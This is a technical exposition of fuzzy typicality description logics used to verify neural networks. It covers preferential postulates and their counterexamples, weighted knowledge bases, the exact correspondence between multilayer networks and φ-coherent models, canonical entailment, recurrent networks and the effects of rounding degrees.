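If T(A) ⊑ C ≥ 1 and not T(A) ⊑ ¬B ≥ 1, then T(A ⊓ B) ⊑ C ≥ 1

Alviano and colleagues show that it fails with a knowledge base that fixes the degrees of two individuals, a and b:

| Individual | A | B | C | A ⊓ B |
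|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the model that contains only these two, a is the typical A. Its degree in C is higher than its degree in A, so T(A) ⊑ C has degree 1. Its degree in ¬B is 0 with Gödel negation and 0.7 if negation subtracts the degree from 1. Both are below its degree in A, which is 0.8, so T(A) ⊑ ¬B ≥ 1 is false. The rule would therefore give T(A ⊓ B) ⊑ C ≥ 1. But b is the typical member of A ⊓ B, with degree 0.5, and its degree in C is 0.4, so the inclusion has degree 0.4.

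This could not happen in two-valued logic with a single ranking. There, if "typical As are non-Bs" fails, some typical A is a B, and it is also among the most typical members of A ⊓ B. When membership has degrees, a belongs to B strongly enough to make "typical As are non-Bs" fail, but not strongly enough to be typical of A ⊓ B.

The example network can fail in the same way. Suppose we add the face (0.1, 0, 0.6) to the four sample faces. Its cheeks are raised but it hardly smiles, and its Happy degree is 0.900. The typical happy face is still x1, so T(Happy) ⊑ Smile has degree 1 and T(Happy) ⊑ ¬Cheek has degree 0.8. But the new face has degree 0.6 in Happy ⊓ Cheek, compared with 0.2 for x1. This makes it the typical happy face with raised cheeks, so T(Happy ⊓ Cheek) ⊑ Smile has degree 0.1.

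Lehmann and Magidor argue that the conditionals entailed by any knowledge base should satisfy Rational Monotonicity as well as the six postulates. The fuzzy logic does not satisfy this rule, but the rule was already controversial. Kraus and colleagues mention disagreeing about it with Matthew Ginsberg, who based his approach on conditional logic. For verification, the failure mainly means more checks, since a result about typical happy faces does not extend to a subclass just because nothing rules the subclass out.

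### Thresholds below 1

Many of the group's published results have thresholds below 1. With the Gödel functions, five of the six postulates still hold if every "≥ 1" attached to a typicality inclusion becomes "≥ k", but Cautious Monotonicity does not. An invented case with k = 0.5 shows why:

| Input | A | D | C | A ⊓ D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

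The typical A is x, so T(A) ⊑ D and T(A) ⊑ C both have degree 0.5 and meet the threshold of 0.5. But the typical member of A ⊓ D is y, whose degree in C is 0.1, so T(A ⊓ D) ⊑ C fails. The proof does not carry over because it requires every typical A to have a degree in D at least as high as its degree in A. At a threshold of 0.5, a typical A's degree in D can be well below its degree in A, and a less typical A can then have a higher degree in A ⊓ D.

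The face (0.1, 0, 0.6) causes the same failure at k = 0.2. With it in the sample, T(Happy) ⊑ Cheek and T(Happy) ⊑ Smile both pass, but T(Happy ⊓ Cheek) ⊑ Smile fails with degree 0.1. So if a network passes T(happiness) ⊑ au12 at 2/5, we cannot use that result to narrow the class from happy faces to happy faces with AU12. We can still use the And rule to combine it with another result at 2/5.

### Other fuzzy functions

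The And and Or rules both fail with the Łukasiewicz and product functions, as Alviano and colleagues report. A single input is enough for a counterexample to each rule. For And, suppose the input belongs to A, C and D to degree 0.8. T(A) ⊑ C and T(A) ⊑ D then have degree 1, but the input's degree in C ⊓ D is 0.6 under Łukasiewicz and 0.64 under product, so T(A) ⊑ C ⊓ D has degree 0.8 under both. For Or, suppose the input belongs to A, B and C to degree 0.5. T(A) ⊑ C and T(B) ⊑ C then have degree 1, but the input's degree in A ⊔ B is 1 under Łukasiewicz and 0.75 under product, so T(A ⊔ B) ⊑ C has degree 0.5 and 0.667 respectively.

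Cautious Monotonicity also fails with these functions, even when its premises have degree 1. Suppose one input has degree 0.8 in A, C and D, and another has degree 0.7 in A, 0 in C and 1 in D. The first is the typical A, so "typical As are Cs" and "typical As are Ds" both have degree 1. But the first input's degree in A ⊓ D is 0.6 or 0.64, depending on the function, and the second's is 0.7. The second is therefore the typical member of A ⊓ D, and its degree in C is 0. These failures are a good reason to use the Gödel functions for verification, even though Gödel implication can drop suddenly when two degrees barely differ.

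*Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics* proves the six rules for a propositional version of the logic with Gödel functions, and adds that they also hold in Zadeh's logic, which uses the same minimum and maximum. The claim about Zadeh's logic would be correct with Gödel's implication, but it fails with the usual Zadeh implication, max(1 − a, b). If the highest degree in C is 0.5, then T(C) ⊑ C has degree 0.5 under the graded T, which violates Reflexivity.

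### The all-or-nothing reading of T

The group's earlier T was crisp, giving every typical input degree 1. Under that T, Reflexivity fails whenever the highest degree in C is below 1, as it always is for a unit with a logistic activation function. Giordano proved in *On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality* that the other five postulates hold at degree 1 with the Gödel functions, but without Reflexivity the relation is not preferential.

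With the weaker condition T(A) ⊑ C > 0, Reflexivity holds but Cautious Monotonicity fails, because the typical As might belong to D only slightly, and other inputs can then be typical of A ⊓ D. Changing y's degree in C from 0.1 to 0 in the previous table gives an example. Giordano repaired the rule by strengthening one premise:

If T(A) ⊑ D ≥ 1 and T(A) ⊑ C > 0, then T(A ⊓ D) ⊑ C > 0

This restores a version of all six rules, but it mixes two readings of the same kind of statement. The graded T is simpler. A typical C keeps its degree in C, so Reflexivity holds at degree 1 under all three families of functions. The other five rules also hold with the Gödel functions, without changing any premise.

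For the Łukasiewicz and product functions, And holds at degree 1 under the crisp T but can fail under the graded T. Under the crisp T, the premises force the typical As to have degree 1 in both C and D, and "1 and 1" is 1 in every family. The graded T accepts lower degrees, such as the 0.8 in the example above, and these functions can then give the conjunction a lower degree than either conjunct.

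### Yellow birds

The six postulates are safe but weak. From "birds normally fly", people readily conclude that yellow birds normally fly, because color has nothing to do with flying. The postulates do not allow this conclusion. Cautious Monotonicity would allow it only if typical birds were yellow. Considering only models that satisfy Rational Monotonicity does not help, because Lehmann and Magidor prove that the conditionals true in all of those models are the same as those true in all preferential models. Some models contain yellow birds that do not fly.

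Logicians therefore select among the models of a knowledge base, and Alviano and colleagues do this with weights. Their example has three weighted inclusions for Bird and three for Penguin:

| Typical birds | Weight | Typical penguins | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| fly | +20 | are birds | +100 |
| have wings | +50 | fly | −70 |
| have feathers | +50 | are black | +50 |

An individual's sum for Bird is the total of these weights, each multiplied by the individual's degree for that property. The models of the knowledge base must order individuals in line with their sums. Reddy, a red bird that flies and has wings and feathers, scores 20 + 50 + 50 = 120 as a bird. Opus, which has wings and feathers but does not fly, scores 100. If Reddy were yellow, the sum would still be 120, because no weight for Bird depends on color.

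This explains why color should not matter, but Giordano notes that a formal proof would require a domain containing a typical bird that is yellow. If some typical bird is at least as yellow as it is a bird, then all typical yellow birds are typical birds, so they fly if typical birds do. But if the only yellow bird in the domain is flightless, "typical yellow birds fly" is false in that domain, whatever the weights.

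The same difference appears between a sample and the full set of inputs, because a feature that the network ignores can still change the result on a sample. Suppose the example network had an input Hat with weight 0. Over all possible inputs, the typical happy face in a hat has a full smile, because wearing a hat does not affect Happy. But if x3 were the only one of the four sample faces with a hat, T(Happy ⊓ Hat) ⊑ Smile would have degree 0.6 on the sample, even though T(Happy) ⊑ Smile has degree 1.

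### Penguins and their wings

Lehmann and Magidor's way of selecting models, rational closure, handles yellow birds but not penguins. As they point out, exceptional classes do not inherit the general properties of the classes above them. Penguins are exceptional birds because they do not fly, so rational closure does not let us conclude that they have wings either. According to *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019), Judea Pearl called this the blockage of property inheritance, and it is a case of what Benferhat and colleagues named the drowning problem.

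*Possibility and Necessity Functions over Non-classical Logics* (2013) applies Pearl's ranking method to an example about penguins. The method puts "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly" in a higher layer than "birds fly" and "birds have wings". For a penguin, the two layers conflict over flying, so the method discards the whole lower layer, including the rule about wings, which caused no conflict.

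Lehmann's lexicographic closure avoids this by counting the rules that each situation satisfies within a layer. A winged penguin and a wingless one both break "birds fly", but only the wingless one also breaks "birds have wings", so the winged one is more normal. *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (2020) shows that system W, a more recent method, also supports the conclusion that penguins have wings. The problem still arises when researchers extend rational closure to new logics, for instance in *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026), where lexicographic closure again solves it.

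Weights solve it by letting one class contribute to another. Alviano and colleagues give Opus degree 0.8 in both Bird and Black, and Reddy degree 1 in Bird and 0 in Black:

| | Sum for Bird | Sum for Penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy | 20 + 50 + 50 = 120 | 100 − 70 = 30 |
| Opus | 50 + 50 = 100 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 120 |

Reddy is a more typical bird than Opus, but a less typical penguin. A penguin identical to Opus except that it has no wings has a sum of 50 for Bird, so it is a less typical bird than Opus. Because being a bird counts toward being a penguin, it is also a less typical penguin. This holds in the "coherent" models, where a higher sum must mean a higher degree. The weaker "faithful" models also allow the two penguins to have the same degree.

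The link from Penguin to Bird has to be a weighted inclusion for this to work well. Giordano warns that the strict inclusion Penguin ⊑ Bird ≥ 1 would be too strong, because with Gödel functions nothing could then be more typical as a penguin than as a bird.

Alviano and colleagues' account of drowning, which they present as informal, assumes that the penguin's other properties stay the same. If those properties change, the sizes of the degrees matter as well as their order. Suppose the knowledge base contains only the weights, and compare two penguins with wings and feathers. Both are black to degree 0.8, but only one flies. Coherence requires the flying penguin to have the higher degree in Bird but does not limit the gap. If their degrees in Bird are 1 and 0.2, the flying penguin scores 100 − 70 + 40 = 70 as a penguin and the other scores 20 + 40 = 60, so the typical penguin flies despite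 the weight of −70 for flying.

Specifying an activation function removes this freedom. With the logistic function, both penguins have a Bird degree of almost exactly 1, and the flightless one scores higher, about 140 to 70. But the preference for wings becomes tiny, because sums of 100 and 50 give Bird degrees that differ by about 2 × 10⁻²². With these weights, rounding the degrees to a few values would make the winged and wingless penguins equally typical.

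## The theorem that a network is a weighted knowledge base

People chose the weights in the penguin example, but a trained network already has weights, and in 2020 Giordano and Theseider Dupré proposed using them as the weights of a knowledge base. Alviano and colleagues later proved that this translation is exact, meaning that every element of a φ-coherent model of the knowledge base is a state in which all the network's equations hold, and every such state can appear in a model. The entailment method depends on this result, because deductions from a knowledge base apply to a network only if the knowledge base describes that network correctly.

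### From connections to weighted inclusions

Each unit gets a concept name. For each connection from unit j to unit k with weight w, the knowledge base contains

T(C_k) ⊑ C_j, with weight w

The unit that receives the signal is on the left and the unit that sends it is on the right. The concept ⊤ can stand for the constant input of 1 whose weight is the bias. The example network has three connections and a bias, so its knowledge base has four inclusions:

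| Weighted inclusion | Weight |
|---|---|
| T(Happy) ⊑ Smile | +6 |
| T(Happy) ⊑ Frown | −4 |
| T(Happy) ⊑ Cheek | +6 |
| T(Happy) ⊑ ⊤ | −2 |

Alviano and colleagues don't list the bias inclusion separately in their construction, but it is necessary for their proofs, and they count it in their experiment. Their happiness network has 17 inputs, hidden layers of 50 and 25 units, and one output. It therefore has 850 + 1,250 + 25 = 2,125 connections and 76 biases, which add up to the 2,201 weighted inclusions they report. Without its bias inclusion, the example knowledge base would assign a Happy degree of 0.5 instead of 0.119 to a face with all three inputs at 0.

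The knowledge base contains no strict inclusions and no statements about individuals. Smile, Frown and Cheek are input units, so no connection leads into them and they have no weighted inclusions. Their degrees can therefore take any value from 0 to 1. In a network with hidden layers, each hidden or output unit has weighted inclusions about the units in the layer before it.

A weighted inclusion does not have to be true in a model. T(Happy) ⊑ Frown is in the knowledge base, but its degree on the four sample faces is 0, because the typical happy face does not frown. The inclusion subtracts 4 times the degree of Frown from a face's sum for Happy. A positive weight doesn't make an inclusion true either. T(Happy) ⊑ Cheek has weight +6, but its degree on the four faces is only 0.2.

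### Faithful, coherent and φ-coherent models

A model of the knowledge base has to respect the weights, and Alviano and colleagues define three ways of doing so. Suppose C has weighted inclusions T(C) ⊑ D₁, …, T(C) ⊑ D_m with weights w₁, …, w_m. The weight of an element x for C is

W(x) = w₁·D₁(x) + … + w_m·D_m(x), if C(x) > 0

W(x) = −∞, if C(x) = 0

In Giordano and Theseider Dupré's two-valued version, these sums define the ordering. In the fuzzy version, the degrees of membership already order the elements, so in a model the degrees must agree with the sums. The conditions below apply to every concept C that has weighted inclusions and to all elements x and y.

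| Kind of model | Condition |
|---|---|
| Faithful | If C(x) > C(y), then W(x) > W(y) |
| Coherent | C(x) > C(y) exactly when W(x) > W(y) |
| φ-coherent | C(x) = φ(w₁·D₁(x) + … + w_m·D_m(x)) |

The next table shows four ways to assign Happy degrees to the sample faces. Each column is named after the strongest condition its degrees satisfy.

| Input | Sum for Happy | φ-coherent | Coherent | Faithful | None |
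|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5.2 | 0.995 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| x3 | 1.6 | 0.832 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| x4 | −4.0 | 0.018 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The "Coherent" column has the right order, but its values differ from the network's. In the "Faithful" column, x2 and x3 have the same degree although their sums differ, so the column is not coherent. The last column is not even faithful, because x2 has a higher degree than x1 but a lower sum. Faithfulness is a weak condition. A model in which every face is Happy to degree 0.5 satisfies it, since no face has a higher degree than another.

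The bias also has no effect on whether a model is faithful or coherent, because removing the bias inclusion adds 2 to every finite sum and leaves their order unchanged. Only φ-coherence depends on the size of the sums, so only it can determine the network's outputs.

Alviano and colleagues relate the three classes as follows in their Proposition 1:

- Every coherent model is faithful.
- If φ is non-decreasing, every φ-coherent model is faithful.
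- If φ is strictly increasing, every φ-coherent model is coherent.

The first point holds because coherence includes the faithfulness condition. For the second, suppose C(x) > C(y) in a φ-coherent model. If C(y) = 0, then W(y) is −∞ and W(x) is higher. Otherwise C(x) = φ(W(x)) and C(y) = φ(W(y)). If W(x) were no greater than W(y), then with φ non-decreasing, C(x) would be no greater than C(y), which contradicts the assumption. When φ is strictly increasing, a higher sum also gives a higher degree, which is the other half of coherence.

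The logistic function is strictly increasing, so φ-coherent models of the example knowledge base are also coherent. The function φ(u) = min(max(u, 0), 1), which cuts off at 0 and 1, is only non-decreasing. It would give x1, x2 and x3 the same degree, 1, despite their different sums, so the model would be faithful but not coherent.

In *Verifying Properties of a MultiLayer Network for the Recognition of Basic Emotions*, Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues state φ-coherence as C(x) = φ(W(x)), whereas the journal article uses the plain sum in place of W(x). The two versions agree when C(x) is above 0. When C(x) is 0, W(x) is −∞, so the version with W requires φ(−∞) to be 0. If φ(−∞) is taken to be 0, the logistic function's limit, a model could give x1 a Happy degree of 0 although the network's output is 0.995. The theorem needs the plain sum, which rules this out because φ(5.2) is not 0.

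### The two directions of the theorem

In one direction, the network provides models of its knowledge base. Proposition 6 states that the network's interpretation over any non-empty set of inputs Δ, even a single face, is a φ-coherent model of the knowledge base. The interpretation must have a concept name for every unit, not only for those of interest.

The proof follows from the definitions. Let k be a unit with incoming connections and x an input in Δ. The network computes

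y_k(x) = φ_k(w_k0·1 + w_k1·y_1(x) + … + w_km·y_m(x))

where w_k0 is the bias and φ_k is the activation function of unit k. Each activation y_j(x) is by definition the degree C_j(x), and the constant 1 is the degree of x in ⊤. Substituting these gives

C_k(x) = φ_k(w_k0·⊤(x) + w_k1·C_1(x) + … + w_km·C_m(x))

This is the φ-coherence condition for C_k. It is the only condition to check, because the knowledge base has no strict inclusions or statements about individuals.

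In the other direction, Proposition 7 starts with any φ-coherent model, even one that wasn't built from the network. If we treat the degrees of an element x as activations, so that y_j = C_j(x) for every unit j, the φ-coherence condition becomes the network's equation for each unit with incoming connections. These activations are therefore a stationary state of the network, an assignment of activations that satisfies all the equations.

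In a feedforward network, an element's input degrees determine all its other degrees, layer by layer. Each element of a φ-coherent model is therefore a copy of one input vector together with everything the network computes from it. No φ-coherent model of the example knowledge base can contain a face with Smile 1, Frown 0, Cheek 0.2 and Happy 0.5, because the first three degrees force the fourth to be 0.995. Coherent models can contain such a face, so coherence is not enough for this direction. Earlier work described in the overview by Giordano and colleagues proved that the network's interpretation is a coherent model, under a condition on the activation functions.

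Both proofs are short because φ-coherence has the same form as the equation of a unit. They matter because they show that the knowledge base and the network agree on every input, provided the degrees are not rounded. Methods that extract rules from a network usually produce a simpler approximation, so a property of the rules may be false of the network. The knowledge base is still no easier to read than the network. It has one inclusion per weight, most of them about hidden units without an agreed meaning, and people need a solver to find out what follows from it.

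### Why entailment needs canonical models

Entailment usually means that a statement is true in every model of the knowledge base. This definition is too demanding for typicality inclusions about a network because some models contain very few elements. Consider the φ-coherent model that contains only the face (0, 0, 0). Its Happy degree is 0.119, the highest in the model, so this expressionless face is the typical happy face. Its Smile degree is 0, so T(Happy) ⊑ Smile has degree 0 in this model. The knowledge base therefore would not entail the inclusion at any threshold above 0.

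The same thing happens with every typicality inclusion. If C and D are boolean combinations of units, then T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α is true in all φ-coherent models of a network's knowledge base exactly when C ⊑ D ≥ α is. One half of this is easy, since adding T on the left never lowers an inclusion's degree. For the other half, suppose that C ⊑ D ≥ α fails in some φ-coherent model:

1. The model has an element x for which "C(x) implies D(x)" is below α.
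2. C(x) must be above 0, because 0 implies anything to degree 1.
3. Remove every other element. The result is still a φ-coherent model, because the condition concerns one element at a time, and x keeps its degrees in C and D.
4. With no competitors, x is typical of C, so T(C)(x) = C(x).
5. T(C) ⊑ D therefore has a degree below α in this one-element model, and T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α fails too.

So if entailment considered all models, T would have no effect on the left of an inclusion. The argument does not depend on the choice of fuzzy functions. It would also hold if strict inclusions without T were added, such as a ban on certain combinations of inputs, because removing elements cannot make those inclusions false.

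Alviano and colleagues define a second notion of entailment that considers only canonical models. A φ-coherent model is canonical if, for every element of every φ-coherent model, it contains an element with the same degree in each concept name in the knowledge base. By the two propositions, a canonical model of a feedforward network contains every possible input vector. It therefore contains the face (1, 0, 1), whose Happy degree of φ(10), or about 0.99995, is higher than that of the expressionless face. The face (1, 0, 1) is the only typical happy face, so T(Happy) ⊑ Smile and T(Happy) ⊑ Cheek both have degree 1.

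For this network, the signs of the weights are enough to identify the typical happy face, in which the inputs with positive weights are at 1 and the input with a negative weight is at 0. The signs are no longer enough when a network has hidden layers, because an input can raise both a hidden unit that supports the output and another that opposes it.

The typical face exists if the activation functions are continuous, because the possible inputs form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set reaches its maximum. For feedforward networks, continuity therefore guarantees part of what the logic otherwise has to assume about infinite domains.

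Each role-free inclusion also has the same degree in all canonical models of a feedforward network. The models may contain different numbers of copies of an input, but copies do not change the highest or lowest degree. Checking canonical entailment is therefore equivalent to checking a statement on the set of all possible inputs, which is very large.

A strict inclusion without T that passes on this set also passes on every sample. A typicality inclusion such as T(Happy) ⊑ Cheek may pass on the set but fail on a sample, because the sample may lack the face (1, 0, 1).

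Adding a constraint can also cancel a conclusion. Suppose we add Smile ⊓ Cheek ⊑ ⊥ ≥ 1, which excludes faces that both smile and raise their cheeks. The highest possible sum is now 4, and the faces (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both reach it. The second does not smile, so the degree of T(Happy) ⊑ Smile falls from 1 to 0. Anyone who adds constraints to remove unrealistic inputs therefore has to recheck the typicality statements.

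Alviano and colleagues state that if a knowledge base has a faithful, coherent or φ-coherent model, it also has a canonical model of the same kind, because two models can be combined by placing their domains side by side. This is correct for φ-coherent models, whose condition concerns one element at a time, but not for faithful and coherent models, whose conditions compare elements.

For example, one model might contain only x1, with a Happy degree of 0.3, and another only x2, with a Happy degree of 0.9. Each is coherent because it has no two elements to compare. The combined model is not even faithful, because x2 has the higher degree but the lower sum. A canonical model of either kind would have to contain counterparts of both elements, so the example knowledge base has none. Every statement would then count as entailed, because there is no canonical model in which it could fail. The results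 about networks use φ-coherent models, so this gap does not affect them.

### Which activation functions fit

Both propositions require each unit's activation to be a function of that unit's own weighted sum, with values between 0 and 1. The function may differ from unit to unit and need not be increasing, although the model may not be faithful if it isn't. Logistic units meet this requirement directly, and so do threshold units, which output 0 or 1.

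The hyperbolic tangent fits the theorem after an exact rescaling. If a unit's output is tanh(u), then (tanh(u) + 1)/2 lies between 0 and 1 and equals φ(2u), where φ is the logistic function. Replacing the output with this value leaves the network's behavior unchanged if each outgoing weight w becomes 2w and the receiving unit's bias falls by w.

ReLU outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so its output has no upper limit. In a feedforward network whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, however, one can calculate an upper bound on each unit's sum, layer by layer. Dividing the unit's output by this bound M and multiplying its outgoing weights by M gives an equivalent network with activations from 0 to 1. If Happy were a hidden ReLU unit with the same weights and bias, its largest sum would be 10, so the degrees of x1, x2, x3 and x4 would be 0.52, 0.20, 0.16 and 0. Rescaling doesn't change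 which inputs are typical of the unit, but it changes the result of comparing the unit's degrees with those of another concept. It can also leave most inputs with very low degrees, which makes rounding more damaging.

Softmax is harder to accommodate. Networks often use it in the output layer to turn the sums for several classes into shares that add up to 1:

output_k = e^(u_k) / (e^(u_1) + … + e^(u_n))

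Each output depends on the sums of all the classes. Suppose a network has only two outputs, Happy and Angry:

| Input | Sum for Happy | Sum for Angry | Happy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| b | 1 | −3 | 0.982 |

Input b has a lower sum for Happy but a much higher output, because its sum for Angry is so low. The interpretation built from this network is therefore not even faithful. No function of Happy's sum alone could fix this in general, since an input with sums of 2 and 0 would have an output of 0.881, while a's output is 0.5.

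With two classes, there is a simple solution: the Happy output equals the logistic function of the difference between the sums, so a single logistic unit can replace the softmax layer. With more classes, the Happy output is the logistic function of

u_Happy − ln(sum of e^(u_j) over the other classes)

If the network's inputs are bounded, extra units with rescaled exponential and logarithmic activation functions could compute the second term. The definition of φ-coherence allows this. Dropping softmax and ranking inputs by their raw sums would be simpler, but it would change which inputs are typical. For example, a is a more typical happy face than b by raw sum but a less typical one by output.

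Alviano and colleagues' choice of networks reflects these limits. They used the four-emotion network, which has a softmax output as well as ReLU units, only for model checking, and the all-logistic happiness network for entailment. Model checking does not depend on the theorem, since it requires only that the units in a statement have degrees between 0 and 1. The four-emotion network's size would also be an obstacle to entailment, because with hidden layers of 1,800, 1,200 and 600 units, its knowledge base would contain about 2.9 million weighted inclusions.

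Convolutional layers compute weighted sums with fixed weights, so they fit the construction if their activation functions do. Attention layers, used in the transformer networks behind language models, multiply activations by one another, and a fixed weight on an inclusion cannot represent that product. Alviano and colleagues leave extending the encoding to other kinds of network for future work.

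### Networks with loops

The propositions also cover recurrent networks, in which signals can return to a unit that has already fired. The knowledge base then contains a cycle, which the definitions allow. But the elements of its models correspond to stationary states rather than inputs, and an input may have several stationary states.

Suppose the example network's output also feeds back into itself with weight +10:

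Happy = φ(−2 + 6s − 4f + 6c + 10·Happy)

For the face (0, 0.75, 0), this becomes Happy = φ(−5 + 10·Happy), which has three solutions: about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. A canonical model contains all three. If Happy starts at 0, the network settles near 0.007. It reaches 0.993 only if Happy starts above 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 only if Happy starts exactly there and nothing disturbs it. A statement could therefore fail to be entailed because of a state that the network never reaches in use.

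A feedback weight of −10 causes the opposite problem. The face (1, 0, 1/6) then gives Happy = φ(5 − 10·Happy), whose only solution is 0.5. If the network starts with Happy at 0 and updates in steps, its output soon alternates between about 0.993 and 0.007. Every model that includes this face gives it a Happy degree of 0.5, which the running network never outputs. Proposition 6 assumes that the network settles on every input, so it does not cover this case.

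To describe such behavior, a logic needs a way to refer to time. *Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics* adds the standard operators of linear temporal logic, a formalism for stating properties of sequences of events. Each proposition has a degree at each time step, so an interpretation is in effect a sequence of ordinary interpretations. Each step also has its own preference relations, so the typical happy face at step 3 may differ from the one at step 2. With the Gödel functions, the main operators have these values:

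| Operator | Meaning | Degree at step n |
|---|---|---|
| ○A | A at the next step | The degree of A at step n + 1 |
| ◇A | A eventually | The highest degree of A from step n on |
| □A | A always | The lowest degree of A from step n on |

For the alternating face, ○Happy and ◇Happy both have degree 0.993 at step 0, while □Happy has degree 0 because the output starts at 0. The implication T(Happy) → □Happy ≥ 0.9 requires the typical happy faces at one step to remain happy at all later steps. The alternating face would violate the implication at any step where it was typical and had an output of 0.993. The logic also has bounded versions of the operators, such as "eventually within t steps", which need only a finite run of the network.

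For a network that updates all its units together, the natural counterpart of φ-coherence would require each unit's degree at step n + 1 to equal φ of the weighted sum of degrees at step n. The states in between would no longer have to be stationary. *Temporal Conditional Reasoning with Weighted Knowledge Bases*, by Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, combines the temporal operators with weighted knowledge bases so that more conclusions follow than from preferential entailment alone. *A Temporal, Deontic, Conditional Logic with Typicality*, by the same three authors, adds obligations and permissions, which have no direct bearing on a network's activations.

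### The network as a set of arguments

The group also interprets the same equations as a form of gradual argumentation, which calculates how acceptable each argument is in a graph of arguments that support or attack one another. *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and Back* introduced φ-coherence for gradual argumentation before the group used it for description logics. In the example network, Smile and Cheek each support Happy with weight 6, and Frown attacks it with weight −4. A labelling, which gives each argument a degree, is φ-coherent if the degree of every argument with supporters or attackers equals φ of their weighted sum. Each such labelling corresponds to one element of a φ-coherent model.

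*Many-valued Argumentation, Conditionals and a Probabilistic Semantics for Gradual Argumentation* (2022) allows a different function for each argument, just as units in a network can have different activation functions. It also considers labellings with finitely many values, including just two or three. *A many-valued multi-preferential propositional typicality logic and a conditional interpretation* extends typicality statements to other ways of calculating acceptability. One can then ask whether the labellings that accept one argument most strongly also accept another.

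For a feedforward network, the knowledge base can already express every statement that this translation provides, because the labellings and the elements have the same degrees. The translation's main contribution is to make the typicality logic available for argument graphs that do not come from networks. In *Conditionals and Temporal Conditionals for Gradual Argumentation*, Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré add time through a two-valued temporal logic, which can check trends in the acceptability of arguments. Their 2024 workshop talk lists proofs about transient behavior among its aims. For recurrent networks, such proofs would cover the steps before the network settles, which the stationary-state theorem leaves out.

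## What rounding activations does to a verdict

The translation from network to knowledge base is exact only if a degree can be any number from 0 to 1. The group's programs round degrees to multiples of 1/n, for some whole number n. The face experiments use n = 5, so a face can be happy to degree 0.8 or 1 but nothing in between. Rounding can reverse a verdict. Over all inputs to the example network, "typical happy faces smile" has degree 1 without rounding and degree 0 at n = 5.

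### Why researchers round the degrees

Giordano and Theseider Dupré introduced the rounded semantics for weighted knowledge bases, giving undecidability as their motive. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance correctly. Cerami and Straccia (2011) proved in *On the Undecidability of Fuzzy Description Logics with GCIs with Łukasiewicz t-norm* that it is undecidable whether a fuzzy knowledge base has a model when the knowledge base uses the Łukasiewicz functions, roles, and inclusions between arbitrary concepts. Other researchers had already proved the same for the product functions.

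Cerami and Straccia's proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. The problem is to decide, given a list of word pairs, whether some sequence of pairs spells the same string from the first words as from the second. They write each string as the digits of a number between 0 and 1 and use that number as a degree. Roles lead from each string to the longer ones built from it. The construction needs degrees with unlimited digits, which rounding rules out.

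The undecidability proof does not cover the networks, because their knowledge bases have no roles. The group also uses the Gödel functions, which *Reasoning in Infinitely Valued G-IALCQ* (Borgwardt and Peñaloza, 2015) describes as an exception to the undecidability results. *Non-expansive Fuzzy ALC* (Gebhart, Schröder and Wild, 2025) also reports that Gödel description logics remain decidable even when they are quite expressive. But those logics have no weighted sums or activation functions, so their decidability does not show that verifying the networks is decidable. Undecidability is a good reason for caution about the general logic, but it does not rule out exact verification of these networks.

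The stronger reason for rounding is practical. To find the typical members of a class, *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2023) uses a solver to look for an input with degree 1 in the class, then for one with degree (n − 1)/n, and so on down until it finds one. One more call looks for an input at that degree that violates the statement, so the whole search takes at most n + 1 calls. With infinitely many degrees, there would be no next value to try, and a highest degree might not exist.

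Only some families of fuzzy functions work with degrees rounded to multiples of 1/n. Minimum, maximum and 1 − a always give another multiple of 1/n, and so do the Łukasiewicz functions. The product functions may not. For example, when n = 5, 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.04, which is not a multiple of 0.2.

### What the approximation theorem guarantees

The rounded value [v]ₙ is the multiple of 1/n nearest to v, and a value exactly halfway between two multiples goes to the lower one. At n = 5, for example, 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.901 becomes 1. The rounded activation function is

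φₙ(u) = [φ(u)]ₙ

The function φₙ differs from φ by at most 1/(2n), which is 0.1 at n = 5. A φₙ-coherent model is defined like a φ-coherent one, except that all degrees are multiples of 1/n and φₙ replaces φ.

In the journal article, Alviano and colleagues prove that this is an approximation of the exact semantics. Their Proposition 8 concerns a state, meaning an assignment of a degree to every unit for one input. Round all the degrees in the state, and for each unit compare its rounded degree with the value that φₙ gives for the weighted sum of the rounded degrees feeding into it. The proposition has two parts:

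- If the exact degrees satisfy the unit's equation, the gap between the two values becomes as small as we like when n is large enough.
- If the exact degrees violate the equation, the gap stays above some fixed positive number from some n onward.

The proof uses continuity. As n grows, the rounded degrees approach the exact ones, so the weighted sum and the activation computed from it approach their exact values too. If the two exact values are equal, the gap between the rounded values shrinks to zero. If they differ by d, each rounded value eventually lies within d/3 of its exact value, so the gap is at least d/3.

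The proposition therefore requires a continuous activation function. The exact theorem covers units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, but this proposition does not. The functions for "and", "or" and "not" must also be continuous, which excludes Gödel negation because it jumps at 0.

Alviano and colleagues also warn that, at a given n, a true state may fail the rounded condition and a false one may pass it. Both happen in the example network at n = 5 with the face (0.69, 0, 0.09). Its exact sum is 2.68 and its Happy degree is 0.936, which rounds to 1. But its inputs round to (0.6, 0, 0), for which the sum is 1.6 and φ₅ gives 0.8. The true state fails because its rounded Happy degree is 1 and the condition requires 0.8. A false state that gives the face a Happy degree of 0.8 passes. At n = 100 the inputs need no rounding, so the true state passes and the false one fails.

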